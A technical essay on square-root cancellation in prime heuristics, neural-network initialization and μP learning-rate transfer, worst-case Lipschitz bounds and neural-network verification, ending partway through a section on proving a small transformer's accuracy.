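Sometimes only a proof shows that a correction is needed. The equation x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions in positive integers, but a probabilistic count that ignores its algebraic structure predicts infinitely many. There are about N² pairs (x, y) with both numbers between N and 2N, and a number near N³ is a cube with probability of order 1/N², so each doubling of N should add about the same expected number of solutions.

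The corrections for small primes leave much less freedom, because each comes from counting remainders, with nothing to adjust, and the same rule has to work for every pattern. For twin primes up to 100 million, the predicted count is accurate to about one part in 8,000. Hardy and Littlewood reached the same formulas by a different argument, the circle method, which AMS's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* calls convincing but not rigorous.

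The formulas are also compatible with each other. *A note on the Cramér-Granville model* (Táfula, 2025) proves this by showing that some set of integers satisfies both the predicted counts for prime values of polynomials and for the ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes. However, the proof guarantees only that the set contains a vanishing share of the actual primes, so a set can satisfy all these formulas and still differ greatly from the primes.

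The best evidence against the skeptic is that a correction made for one purpose also explains something else. The random model allows even "primes", and excluding multiples of small primes was an obvious fix. Pintz points out that this fix, combined with Buchstab's theorem, would have led to the irregularities Maier discovered, and that mathematicians could have noticed this decades earlier.

There is more reason to doubt the random model's predictions for extreme values. Some reasonable models give 1 as the constant for the largest gaps between primes, others give 1.12, and no available computation can decide between them. In *Primes in short intervals*, Granville and Lumley (2020) predict the largest number of primes in intervals of length up to about ln²x, and report that the data "somewhat" support their conjectures but leave room for modifications.

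## How neural networks are initialized

A program draws the weights of a new neural network independently at random before training begins, whereas the primes only resemble random numbers. The designer decides how large the weights should be, and the usual choices rely on square-root cancellation.

In a layer of width 4,096 whose inputs all have size 1 and whose weights are ±1/64 with random signs, each neuron adds 4,096 products of size 1/64. The sum, before the ReLU, typically has size about √4096/64 = 1. If all the products had the same sign, it would have size 64. To guarantee a size of at most 1, the designer would have to make the weights 64 times smaller. The typical size would then be only 1/64, and three such layers would shrink a typical signal by a factor of about 260,000.

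An input whose signs match those of a neuron's weights can push that neuron's value to 64, but no input can do this to many neurons at once. The layer's weight matrix has an operator norm of about 2, so the squares of all 4,096 values add up to at most about 4 × 4,096, and at most about four of the values can reach 64.

### Choosing the variance

Suppose a neuron has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and independent weights with mean zero and variance v. Its value before the ReLU is s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The cross terms in s² average to zero, so

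E[s²] = v(x₁² + … + xₙ²).

If a neuron's n inputs have a mean square of 1 and its weights have mean zero and variance v, the weighted sum of the inputs has variance nv, so v = 1/n preserves the scale from one layer to the next. Practitioners call this choice LeCun initialization, after Yann LeCun. The calculation assumes that the weights are independent, but the inputs may depend on each other in any way.

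Training also sends signals backward through the network. These signals are gradients, the rates at which the network's error changes with each quantity inside it, and they determine how each weight is changed. The gradient at a neuron is a weighted sum over the neurons it feeds. If there are n_out of these, preserving the scale of the gradients requires v = 1/n_out, which conflicts with the forward condition v = 1/n_in unless the two layers have equal width. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed the compromise v = 2/(n_in + n_out). With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this multiplies the mean square by 0.4 going forward and by 1.6 going backward. The common rule at the time was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n), so each layer reduced the mean square to a third.

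Glorot and Bengio assumed an activation function that is nearly linear around zero, but ReLU sets all negative values to zero. If s is equally likely to be positive or negative, this removes half of its mean square, and the next layer needs v = 2/n to compensate. He, Zhang and colleagues derived this variance in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), and using it is now called He initialization.

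Any error in v compounds, because each layer multiplies the mean square by nv/2. After 50 layers that started with a mean square of 1:

| Variance of the weights | Mean square | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 2/n | 1 | 1 |
| 10% too large | 117 | 11 |
| 10% too small | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1/n, without the factor of 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

In practice, moderate errors in initialization do little harm. He and colleagues trained image classifiers of different depths with and without the factor of 2. A 14-layer network reached nearly the same final error rate either way (33.82% and 33.90%). A 22-layer network also learned in both cases, though its error started to fall earlier with the factor. A 30-layer network learned with the factor but made no progress without it.

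The derivation of the backward condition assumes that the gradient reaching a neuron is independent of whether its ReLU is on or off. In *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, Nguyen (2021) calls the original derivations heuristic and replaces them with a proof for ReLU networks. The variances derived by assuming independence were correct.

*Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that, with He initialization, the values in a wide network keep their size but depend less and less on the input as depth increases. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length, the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors rises from 0 to 0.32 after one ReLU layer and to about 0.99 after 50. Batch normalization counteracts this by shifting and rescaling each neuron's values across a batch of inputs, which removes the part that all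 the inputs share.

### Why training changes the scale

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. One step on one example changes wᵢ by −ηgxᵢ, where g is the gradient at the neuron and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. If the network then receives the same example again, the neuron's value changes by

−ηg(x₁² + … + xₙ²).

No term in the bracket is negative, so nothing cancels and the sum grows like n. At width 4,096, weight changes of size 1/4,096 are enough to change the value by about 1. That is as much as the initial weights contribute, although each initial weight is 64 times larger.

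The update affects other examples too. Inputs from a ReLU are never negative, so the products of two examples' inputs can't cancel either. They add up to about 0.32n even if the two examples were unrelated before the ReLU. Changes too small to notice in any single weight can dominate the total, just as a slight correlation shared by every pair of signs can. Estimating a trained neuron's value as if its weights were independent leaves out this contribution.

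Training also makes a layer's later inputs depend on its initial weights. This does not change the scale in a hidden layer, because the initial matrix has an operator norm of about 2 for variance 1/n and 2.8 for variance 2/n, so it can't stretch any input by more than that factor. The scale can change in the output layer, where a single output has one row of n weights. If these weights have size 1/√n, and inputs of size 1 come to match them in sign, the output is √n.

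### The maximal update parametrization

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Greg Yang and Edward Hu work out what this means for the learning rate. Their example is a network without ReLU. It computes a hidden vector h from the input, multiplies it by an n × n matrix W, and takes the inner product of Wh with a vector V of output weights. The entries of h have size 1, and those of W and V have size 1/√n. If χ is the rate at which the error changes with the output, one step of gradient descent on W alone changes

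- the hidden vector Wh by −ηχ‖h‖²V;
- the output by −ηχ‖h‖²‖V‖².

Since ‖h‖² is about n and ‖V‖² is about 1, the output changes by about ηn. To keep this change from growing with width, η must be at most about 1/n. But then each entry of Wh changes only by about the size of an entry of V, which is 1/64 at width 4,096. Hidden layers therefore learn less as the network gets wider, and in the limit of infinite width, training only recombines features that the random initial weights produced.

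The solution is to give the output weights size 1/n instead of 1/√n. Then ‖V‖² is about 1/n, and with a learning rate of 1 both the output and the entries of Wh change by about 1 at any width. The learning rate for the input weights must be proportional to n, because their gradients have size 1/n and the number of inputs does not grow with the width, so no sum of n terms offsets their small size.

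These rules form the maximal update parametrization, or μP. Yang and Hu prove that, within a broad family of scaling rules, it is the only stable one in which the effect of each layer's updates does not shrink to zero as the width grows.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) extends the rules to Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that each weight changes by roughly η per step, however small its gradient. In a hidden layer, n aligned changes of size η add up to nη, so η must be proportional to 1/n. The complete rules for width n are:

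| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | constant | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate, gradient descent | n | constant | 1/n |
| Learning rate, Adam | constant | 1/n | 1/n |

The standard parametrization instead gives the output weights a variance of 1/n and uses one learning rate for all layers and widths.

### Attention scores

The same choice between √n and n arises when transformers compute attention. The model scores each position it can attend to by taking the inner product of a query vector q from the current position and a key vector k from that position, which is a sum of d products. It then weights each position in proportion to e raised to its score.

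An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each a vector with d entries. If the entries have size 1 and the vectors are unrelated, as they are before training, the score is typically about √d, so transformers usually divide it by √d. But training aligns queries with the keys they should match, and the score of an aligned pair grows in proportion to d. *Tensor Programs V* therefore divides by d.

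For d = 64, an aligned pair has a score of 64, which becomes 8 after division by √d. Its position then gets about 3,000 times the weight of a position with score zero. At d = 256 the score becomes 16, and the ratio rises to about 9 million. Dividing by d instead gives a score of 1 in both cases, which a fixed multiplier can raise to any level, but unrelated pairs then start with scores of only 1/√d, so attention is nearly uniform at first. Many designers avoid the problem by keeping d fixed and widening the model with more attention heads (separate sets of queries and keys), so the two rules differ only by a constant factor.

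### Carrying learning rates from narrow to wide models

If updates have the same effect at every width, the best learning rate for a narrow network should also be good for a wide one. This would save a lot of computation, because the many training runs needed to find the best rate could be done on the narrow network.

*Tensor Programs V* first tested the idea on networks with two hidden layers that classified small images, with widths from 256 to 8,192. Over this range, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten in the standard parametrization but stayed the same with μP. In a translation task, the researchers tuned a model with 4 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 40 million. The median quality score over 25 repetitions was 35.33, compared with 35.00 when they used the same computation to tune the large model directly. Without μP, training with the copied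 settings diverged.

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. The researchers tuned a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, using 7% of the compute needed to train the large one. With the resulting settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The rerun also used a different form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, so the difference in loss may not be due only to the settings.

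*Tensor Programs V* did not explain why the best learning rate stops changing much at widths where widening the network still improves it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) studies networks without nonlinear functions such as ReLU, and *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes that paper's result as the first formal proof of transfer across width. For practical networks, the evidence is still experimental.

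### Depth and operator norms

The best learning rate transfers less reliably across depth than across width. *u-μP* (2024), which tests a variant of the method, found that this rate was the same at every width, shifted slightly with training length and batch size, and shifted more with depth.

Modern networks add the output of each block of layers to a running total. If the L blocks are random and independent, their outputs add up to about √L, so multiplying each by 1/√L keeps the total near 1. Updates to the blocks are not independent, because they all reduce the same error. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, assume that the effects of these updates add up in proportion to L.

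This matters most when a block multiplies by two matrices, W₁ and then W₂. Updating both changes the product W₂W₁ in three ways: through the change in W₁ alone, the change in W₂ alone, and the product of the two changes. With a multiplier of 1/√L, each change must be smaller than its matrix by a factor of √L, or the totals of the first two effects over all L blocks would grow with L. The product of the changes then contributes a total of L · (1/√L)³ = 1/√L, which is 1/16 for 256 blocks. With a multiplier of 1/L, the changes can be as large as the matrices in operator norm, and each of the three effects totals about 1.

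Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2-style language models on 300 million tokens, with widths from 256 to 4,096 and up to 256 blocks. With the 1/L multiplier, the best learning rate hardly changed as width, depth or both increased. With the standard parametrization or the 1/√L multiplier, the best learning rate often did not transfer across model sizes. The standard parametrization seemed to work fairly well when only depth varied, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to the moderate depths they tested.

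The rules for width reduce to a single condition: the operator norms of a hidden matrix and of its updates should not change with width. This explains why optimizers need different learning rates as width grows. Suppose an Adam update to an n × n matrix has entries of size η, and every row has the same pattern of signs or its exact opposite. Its norm is then nη, the same as if all the entries were equal to η. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes all the singular values of an update equal, as they are in a Hadamard matrix. A common variant of Muon scales the update so that its entries have a typical size of 0.2η, which gives it a norm of only 0.2η√n. Keeping the norm constant when width increases from 256 to 4,096 therefore requires dividing Adam's learning rate by 16, but this variant's by only 4.

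### Where the transfer breaks

Longer training runs cast doubt on the explanation for μP's success. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-type language models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. They measured the ratio of how strongly a layer's updates align with its inputs to how strongly its weights do. μP is derived by assuming that this ratio grows like √n, where n is the layer's width. The ratio grew this way only briefly at the start of training, then fell to about 1 at every width.

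One reason is batch size. An update averages the contributions of B tokens. A token's own contribution changes a neuron's value for that token in proportion to the width n. If the tokens are unrelated, each of the others contributes about √n with a random sign, and together they contribute about √(Bn), which is larger than n once B exceeds n. Kosson and colleagues used batches of 1,048,576 tokens. At width 4,096, the other tokens contribute about 65,536 in these units, compared with 4,096 from the token itself. Most of the update then acts on that token like a random vector, so the update's effect again grows like √n. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are strongly correlated, which is why μP's assumption holds at first.

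Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ in the common version of Adam. Over time the initial weights fade and the weight matrix becomes a sum of recent updates, so it aligns with the inputs about as strongly as a new update does. The matrix and the update then depend on width in the same way, so wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights.

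Weight decay determines the size of the updates relative to the weights. Updates in unrelated directions lengthen the weight vector as steps lengthen a random walk, while decay shortens it. The two effects balance when the relative update size is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. If a network becomes m times wider, μP divides η by m. With λ fixed, the relative updates end up smaller by a factor of √m, and Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred poorly between widths. When they multiplied λ by m, a method known as independent weight decay, the relative updates ended up equal at all widths and the learning rates transferred successfully.

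On this account, μP's smaller learning rate matters mainly at the start of training, where it acts as an extra warmup, a period of small steps. Kosson and colleagues got a similar benefit without μP by raising the learning rate exponentially from a low starting value, although training was less stable at high rates. A longer linear warmup was not enough. These results challenge the theory behind μP more than its use in practice, since μP with independent weight decay still worked well. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also notes that μP's benefits appear mainly early in training and that extending them requires adjusting the weight decay.

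Learning-rate transfer can also fail outright. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports a clear instability in large networks trained with a transferred learning rate. Depth increased in proportion to width in these networks, so the instability does not show that transfer across width alone fails.

Optimizers that control the whole update matrix may avoid the problem of changing alignment. An update whose singular values are all equal stretches every input by the same factor, whether or not the input resembles those that produced the update. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon and a related optimizer, Scion, could therefore be better at controlling how fast features change. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) derives a maximal-update condition for such optimizers, and the learning rate that satisfies it does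 not depend on the widths of the hidden layers.

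## Worst-case bounds through many layers

An initialization can keep typical signals at a constant size while still letting a few grow. One example is a ReLU network with 1,024 inputs, 20 layers of width 1,024, no biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) and He initialization (weights of variance 2/n). A small disturbance to the input in a random direction stays about the same size through the last layer.

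A guarantee has to cover every disturbance, so it depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input over all pairs of inputs. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the Lipschitz constant of one layer is at most the operator norm of its matrix, which is about 2√2 by the 2√n law. Multiplying the norms of all 20 layers gives 8¹⁰, so a disturbance is guaranteed to grow by a factor of at most about a billion.

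### Interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation, which takes less computation, stores a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. If each input entry can change by up to ε, a neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ can change by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Under He initialization, the average absolute value of a weight is about 1.13/√n, so for n = 1024 the sum is about 1.13√1024, or 36.

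ReLU halves this factor on average, because an interval and its mirror image are equally likely at initialization, and their widths after ReLU add up to the width of one original interval. ReLU leaves [1, 3] unchanged and shrinks [−3, −1] to a point. It cuts [−1, 3] to [0, 3] and [−3, 1] to [0, 1]. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the resulting growth factor per layer, which is n/2 times the average size of a weight. In the example this is about 18, so 20 layers widen the intervals by a factor of about 10²⁵.

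The product of norms applies to the length of the input change, so comparing it with the interval limit requires a conversion. If all 1,024 inputs change by ε, the input moves a distance of 32ε, and the product of norms limits the change in any one output to about 34 billion times ε. The interval limit is about 400 trillion times larger. For a single layer, the interval limit is smaller, at 36ε compared with 90ε from the norm, and it is exact for each neuron before its ReLU.

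Intervals lose accuracy from the second layer on because they don't record how neurons are related. If two neurons both equal x, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow one to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives exact formulas for networks without ReLU. For these networks, the true range of the outputs depends on the absolute values of the entries in the product of all the weight matrices, while interval arithmetic takes absolute values in each matrix before multiplying.

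Each entry of a product of two matrices is a sum of 1,024 terms with random signs, so taking absolute values before summing removes the square-root cancellation. Mao and colleagues define the tightness of the intervals as the true width divided by the computed width. For two random layers of width n, the tightness is about √(π/(2n)). At n = 1,024 this is 0.04, so the computed intervals are about 25 times too wide. For 20 layers without ReLU, their bound puts the tightness below 10⁻¹⁴.

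### Why the errors multiply

The product of operator norms is too large for a similar reason. It would be exact only if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In a random network these directions are unrelated, so a disturbance that grows by a factor of 2.8 in one layer usually grows much less in the next.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated how much a very wide random network can stretch a small disturbance at a typical input. Close to such an input, the network acts as a single matrix, the product of the weight matrices with the rows of the inactive neurons set to zero. With He initialization and L layers, the square of its largest singular value is about 2eL, where e ≈ 2.718. The largest stretch therefore grows like √L, while the product of norms grows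 exponentially:

| Layers | Random disturbance | Largest stretch at a typical input | Product of operator norms | Growth of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.3 | 8 | 330 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 180 | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 1 | 7.4 | 33,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 1 | 10.4 | 1.1 billion | 10²⁵ |

After 20 layers, the product of the layers' norms is about 100 million times the largest stretch at a typical input. Some of this gap could reflect a real difference between inputs, because an unusual input could switch on a combination of neurons that stretches disturbances much more.

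### Small disturbances that change the answer

Part of the gap between random and worst-case disturbances is real and exists even without layers. Let f(x) = w·x, where the d entries of w are independent with variance 1. Then f(x) is typically about as large as ‖x‖, while w has length about √d. Moving x against w by about ‖x‖/√d is enough to change the sign of f(x). For d = 1,024, this distance is about 3% of the length of x. A random disturbance of the same length changes f(x) by only about 3% of its typical size.

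If the sign of f decides between two classes, the small change that flips it is called an adversarial example. Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham proved in 2020 that random ReLU networks have such examples if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Sébastien Bubeck, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and two colleagues then proved this for general two-layer networks and found adversarial examples experimentally in deeper ones. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to any fixed depth. It shows that the network's gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around a given input, so the network behaves there like the linear function above. A step along the gradient with a relative length of order 1/√d then reverses the sign.

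The constants in this theorem get much worse with depth, and at 20 layers it requires widths astronomically larger than 1,024. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some limit on depth is necessary, because random networks whose depth grows like a suitable power of d can be almost constant. The example network already shows this tendency. Its 20 layers map two perpendicular inputs to vectors with a cosine of about 0.95, so a random output layer gives them opposite signs only about 10% of the time.

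### The true Lipschitz constant

Adversarial examples give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. A proof of an upper bound has to cover every input, and therefore every combination of active neurons. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one output, scaled so that a random disturbance of length 1 changes the output by about 1. With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is between two fixed multiples of √d, whatever the biases. Apart from the constants, this is the same as for the linear function.

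One bound for deeper networks uses a union bound over the patterns of active neurons. A network with d inputs and L hidden layers of width N has N·L neurons, but it can produce at most about (eN/(d + 1))^(L(d+1)) patterns. With 10 inputs and 20 layers of width 1,024, this is about 10⁵²⁹, compared with 10⁶¹⁶⁵ conceivable patterns. The resulting bound grows only slightly with width, but it contains a factor of (3√2)^L. At 20 layers this factor is about 3.6 trillion, which is larger than the product of the layers' norms.

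*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) removed the exponential factor for very wide networks without biases. It proves that the Lipschitz constant is between two fixed multiples of √(d·ln(eL)). This bound grows slowly with depth, since √ln(eL) is 1 for one hidden layer and about 2 for twenty. In such networks, almost none of the growth allowed by the product of norms occurs, and the real worst case is about √d times the typical one, up to a small factor.

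The theorem does not cover the example, because it requires a width of at least some constant times dL⁶ln(eL). For 1,024 inputs and 20 layers, that is 260 billion times the constant. An older theorem quoted by Dirksen and colleagues applies to narrower networks and limits the stretch through the hidden layers to 2^L, up to logarithmic factors. For the example, this is around a million, so the true worst case is probably between 10 and a million.

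These bounds hold for almost all random networks, but they do not certify any particular network. Computing the exact constant for a given network is NP-hard. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that a form of this hardness persists even for the simplest convex networks without biases.

The product of norms also appears in some theorems on generalization, which bound how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. A 2017 bound by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky is proportional to this product divided by the square root of the number of training examples. Canceling a product of a billion would take about 10¹⁸ examples, unless the network separated the classes by a correspondingly large margin.

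### Keeping track of relations between neurons

Verifiers, the programs that prove such guarantees, can improve on interval bounds by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier ones. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. If z can't change sign, ReLU is exactly linear. The verifier substitutes these bounds layer by layer until it reaches the input, so terms with opposite signs can cancel before it takes absolute values.

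Let a and b both equal ReLU(x), where x is between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives only a − b ≤ 1. Another method uses the linear bounds a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2, the x terms cancel, giving a − b ≤ 1/2, while α = 0 or α = 1 gives 1 again. Leading verifiers use gradient methods to search for good values of α across thousands of neurons.

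Running the example network once takes 21 million multiplications, and interval arithmetic takes about twice as many. To get linear bounds for every neuron, the verifier must trace each layer back through all the earlier ones, which takes 190 products of 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. That is about 200 billion multiplications, or as much work as running the network 10,000 times.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by considering cases. In the small example, the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. Both neurons are exactly linear in each case, so the verifier proves that a − b = 0. In general, k such splits can produce 2^k cases. Mao and colleagues note that, for the networks and disturbances researchers usually study, typically only about 1% of neurons are unstable, meaning they can switch on or off within the region. In a network with 20,480 neurons, that is still about 205 unstable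 neurons, which allow 2²⁰⁵ combinations. The method is practical only when bounds settle most cases early, without splitting every unstable neuron.

The same approach can find an exact Lipschitz constant. *ExLipBaB* (2026) works with input regions on which the network is linear, and repeatedly splits the set of regions that has the largest upper bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that exact methods based on integer programming are limited to small networks.

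### Semidefinite estimates

A different method uses the fact that ReLU never decreases. For μ > λ > 0, consider ReLU(μx) − ReLU(λx). Adding the two terms' largest slopes gives a Lipschitz bound of μ + λ. But the terms rise together, so their slopes partly cancel in the difference. Using only the fact that ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1 lowers the bound to μ.

For any two inputs u and v, let D = ReLU(u) − ReLU(v). Then D(D − (u − v)) ≤ 0. LipSDP, a method from 2019, multiplies such inequalities by non-negative numbers, one per neuron in a common version, and adds them so that they imply a bound on the whole network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) formulates the search for the best multipliers as a semidefinite program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. This still takes a lot of computation for large networks, because all the layers appear in one matrix constraint.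 *ECLipsE* (2024) reduces the computation by breaking the constraint into smaller ones for individual layers, with comparable results.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, compared the estimates on a three-layer network of width 100 trained to recognize handwritten digits. The product of norms was 26.78, while *ECLipsE* gave an estimate of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. They also tried rescaling the neurons. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number can change the operator norms without changing what the network computes. The best rescaling they found lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half of the reduction *ECLipsE* achieved, in about a ninth of the time.

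Kuang and colleagues cite comparisons in other networks where the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Semidefinite estimates can also be far too large, because they ignore biases, which determine where each neuron switches on and therefore whether many neurons are steep at the same input. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU layers of width d in which changing only the biases moves the true constant from zero to order d. An estimate that ignores biases must therefore be at least of order d for these layers, even when the true constant is zero.

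### Training networks to be easy to verify

We can train the network so that easily computed bounds are useful, instead of improving the bounds themselves. Certified training computes a worst-case loss, often with interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Starting this training from He initialization is difficult because the interval widths grow exponentially with depth. Shi and colleagues propose smaller initial weights that keep the widths constant. In a layer of width 1,024, these weights are 18 times smaller than He's, so typical signals also shrink by a factor of 18 per layer. Shi and colleagues add batch normalization to every layer to restore the scale.

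Interval training works partly by suppressing cancellation. Mao and colleagues prove that for two layers without ReLU, intervals are exact only if all the weight products linking a given input to a given output have the same sign. If the intervals are exact and the two layers combine into a d × d matrix with no zero weights, at most 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 2,047 out of about a million at width 1,024.

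This restriction reduces accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on small color images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 2/255 of its range. The last column gives the share of test images that a verifier proved the network classifies correctly under every such change:

| Training method | Accuracy | Tightness of intervals | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
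| Intervals as a weak penalty | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| Intervals on small parts of the region | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Intervals on the whole region | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

The second row uses accuracy figures from earlier work. The network most verifiable by interval arithmetic has the fewest proved images, because it misclassifies many images even before they are changed. A small increase in tightness is enough if a stronger verifier then does the proof. But for changes of up to 8/255, the two methods that rely most on intervals had the most proved images, about 31% each.

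### What verifiers can do in 2026

Verifiers compete each year on a shared set of problems. Each problem specifies a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier must prove the condition or find an input that violates it before time runs out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in that track.

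The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the condition in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. It combines linear bounds, optimized slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry with optimized linear bounds but no branching, found 1,007 violations but only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

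The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark on sentence classification, whose networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Other networks in the main track were much larger:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
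| Classifying images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The example network would have about 21 million parameters, so size alone doesn't put it out of range. Difficulty also depends on how the network was trained and how large the input region is. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. All the problems cover limited regions of inputs, unlike proofs of a network's accuracy over its whole input distribution.

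One benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v hidden neurons, and proving the required condition amounts to proving that no assignment satisfies the formula. The competition used at most 100 variables. The earlier random formula, with 10,000 variables and 60,000 clauses, would need 80,000 hidden neurons. It is almost certainly unsatisfiable, but proving this is probably infeasible.

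Width can also make trained networks harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained for certification, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them. For changes of up to 2/255 on ten-class color images, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered the share of images proved robust from 66.0% to 60.3%. Timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, so the wider network may still be robust on more images, with a maximum of 74.6% compared with 72.6% for the narrower one. Of the other two comparisons, one showed almost no change in timeouts and the other showed a rise from 2.4% to 4.0%.

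The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition. A reported violation is easy to check by running the network on the input, but the competition does not yet require a checkable proof when a verifier reports that a condition holds. The organizers call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal.

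## A small transformer with proven accuracy

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, devised 102 strategies for proving their accuracy, and ran every strategy on every network. The proofs cover all possible inputs. The shortest proofs gave weak guarantees, largely because of "structureless noise", their term for small errors with no visible pattern. A prover must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way.

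### How the networks find the largest number

The numbers range from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network has a single attention head, works with vectors of 32 entries, and has no ReLU layer. Training used fewer than 2.5% of the inputs, but the networks average 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

All the networks work in much the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies each number in proportion to its attention weight. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

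The scores come from a 64 × 64 matrix. Its rows correspond to the last number in the sequence, where the network gives its answer, and its columns to the number it is scoring. The matrix is close to rank one, because its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. The rows are nearly identical, so the last number hardly affects how the network scores the others.

### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

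The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The next proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show that the worst cases contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network passes a slightly stricter test on these cases, it is also correct on inputs that mix several smaller numbers. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows like 64³ instead of 64⁴. It takes about 34 million operations and proves an average accuracy of 0.953.

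Checking every combination of three numbers would take too much computation for a sub-cubic proof. The sub-cubic proofs instead group all the numbers that are far enough below the largest one and use the worst case for the group. An input counts as an error if another number is too close to the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this rule alone counts about 7% of the inputs as errors.

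These proofs also have to bound several contributions to the output separately, which can miss cancellation between them. Suppose we need the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f is k(y) and g is −k(y). The sum is always zero, but f and g may reach their minima at different values of y, and adding the two minima then gives a large negative number. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by averaging f over x, moving this average into g, and then minimizing. This raises the proven accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with almost no extra computation.

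| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
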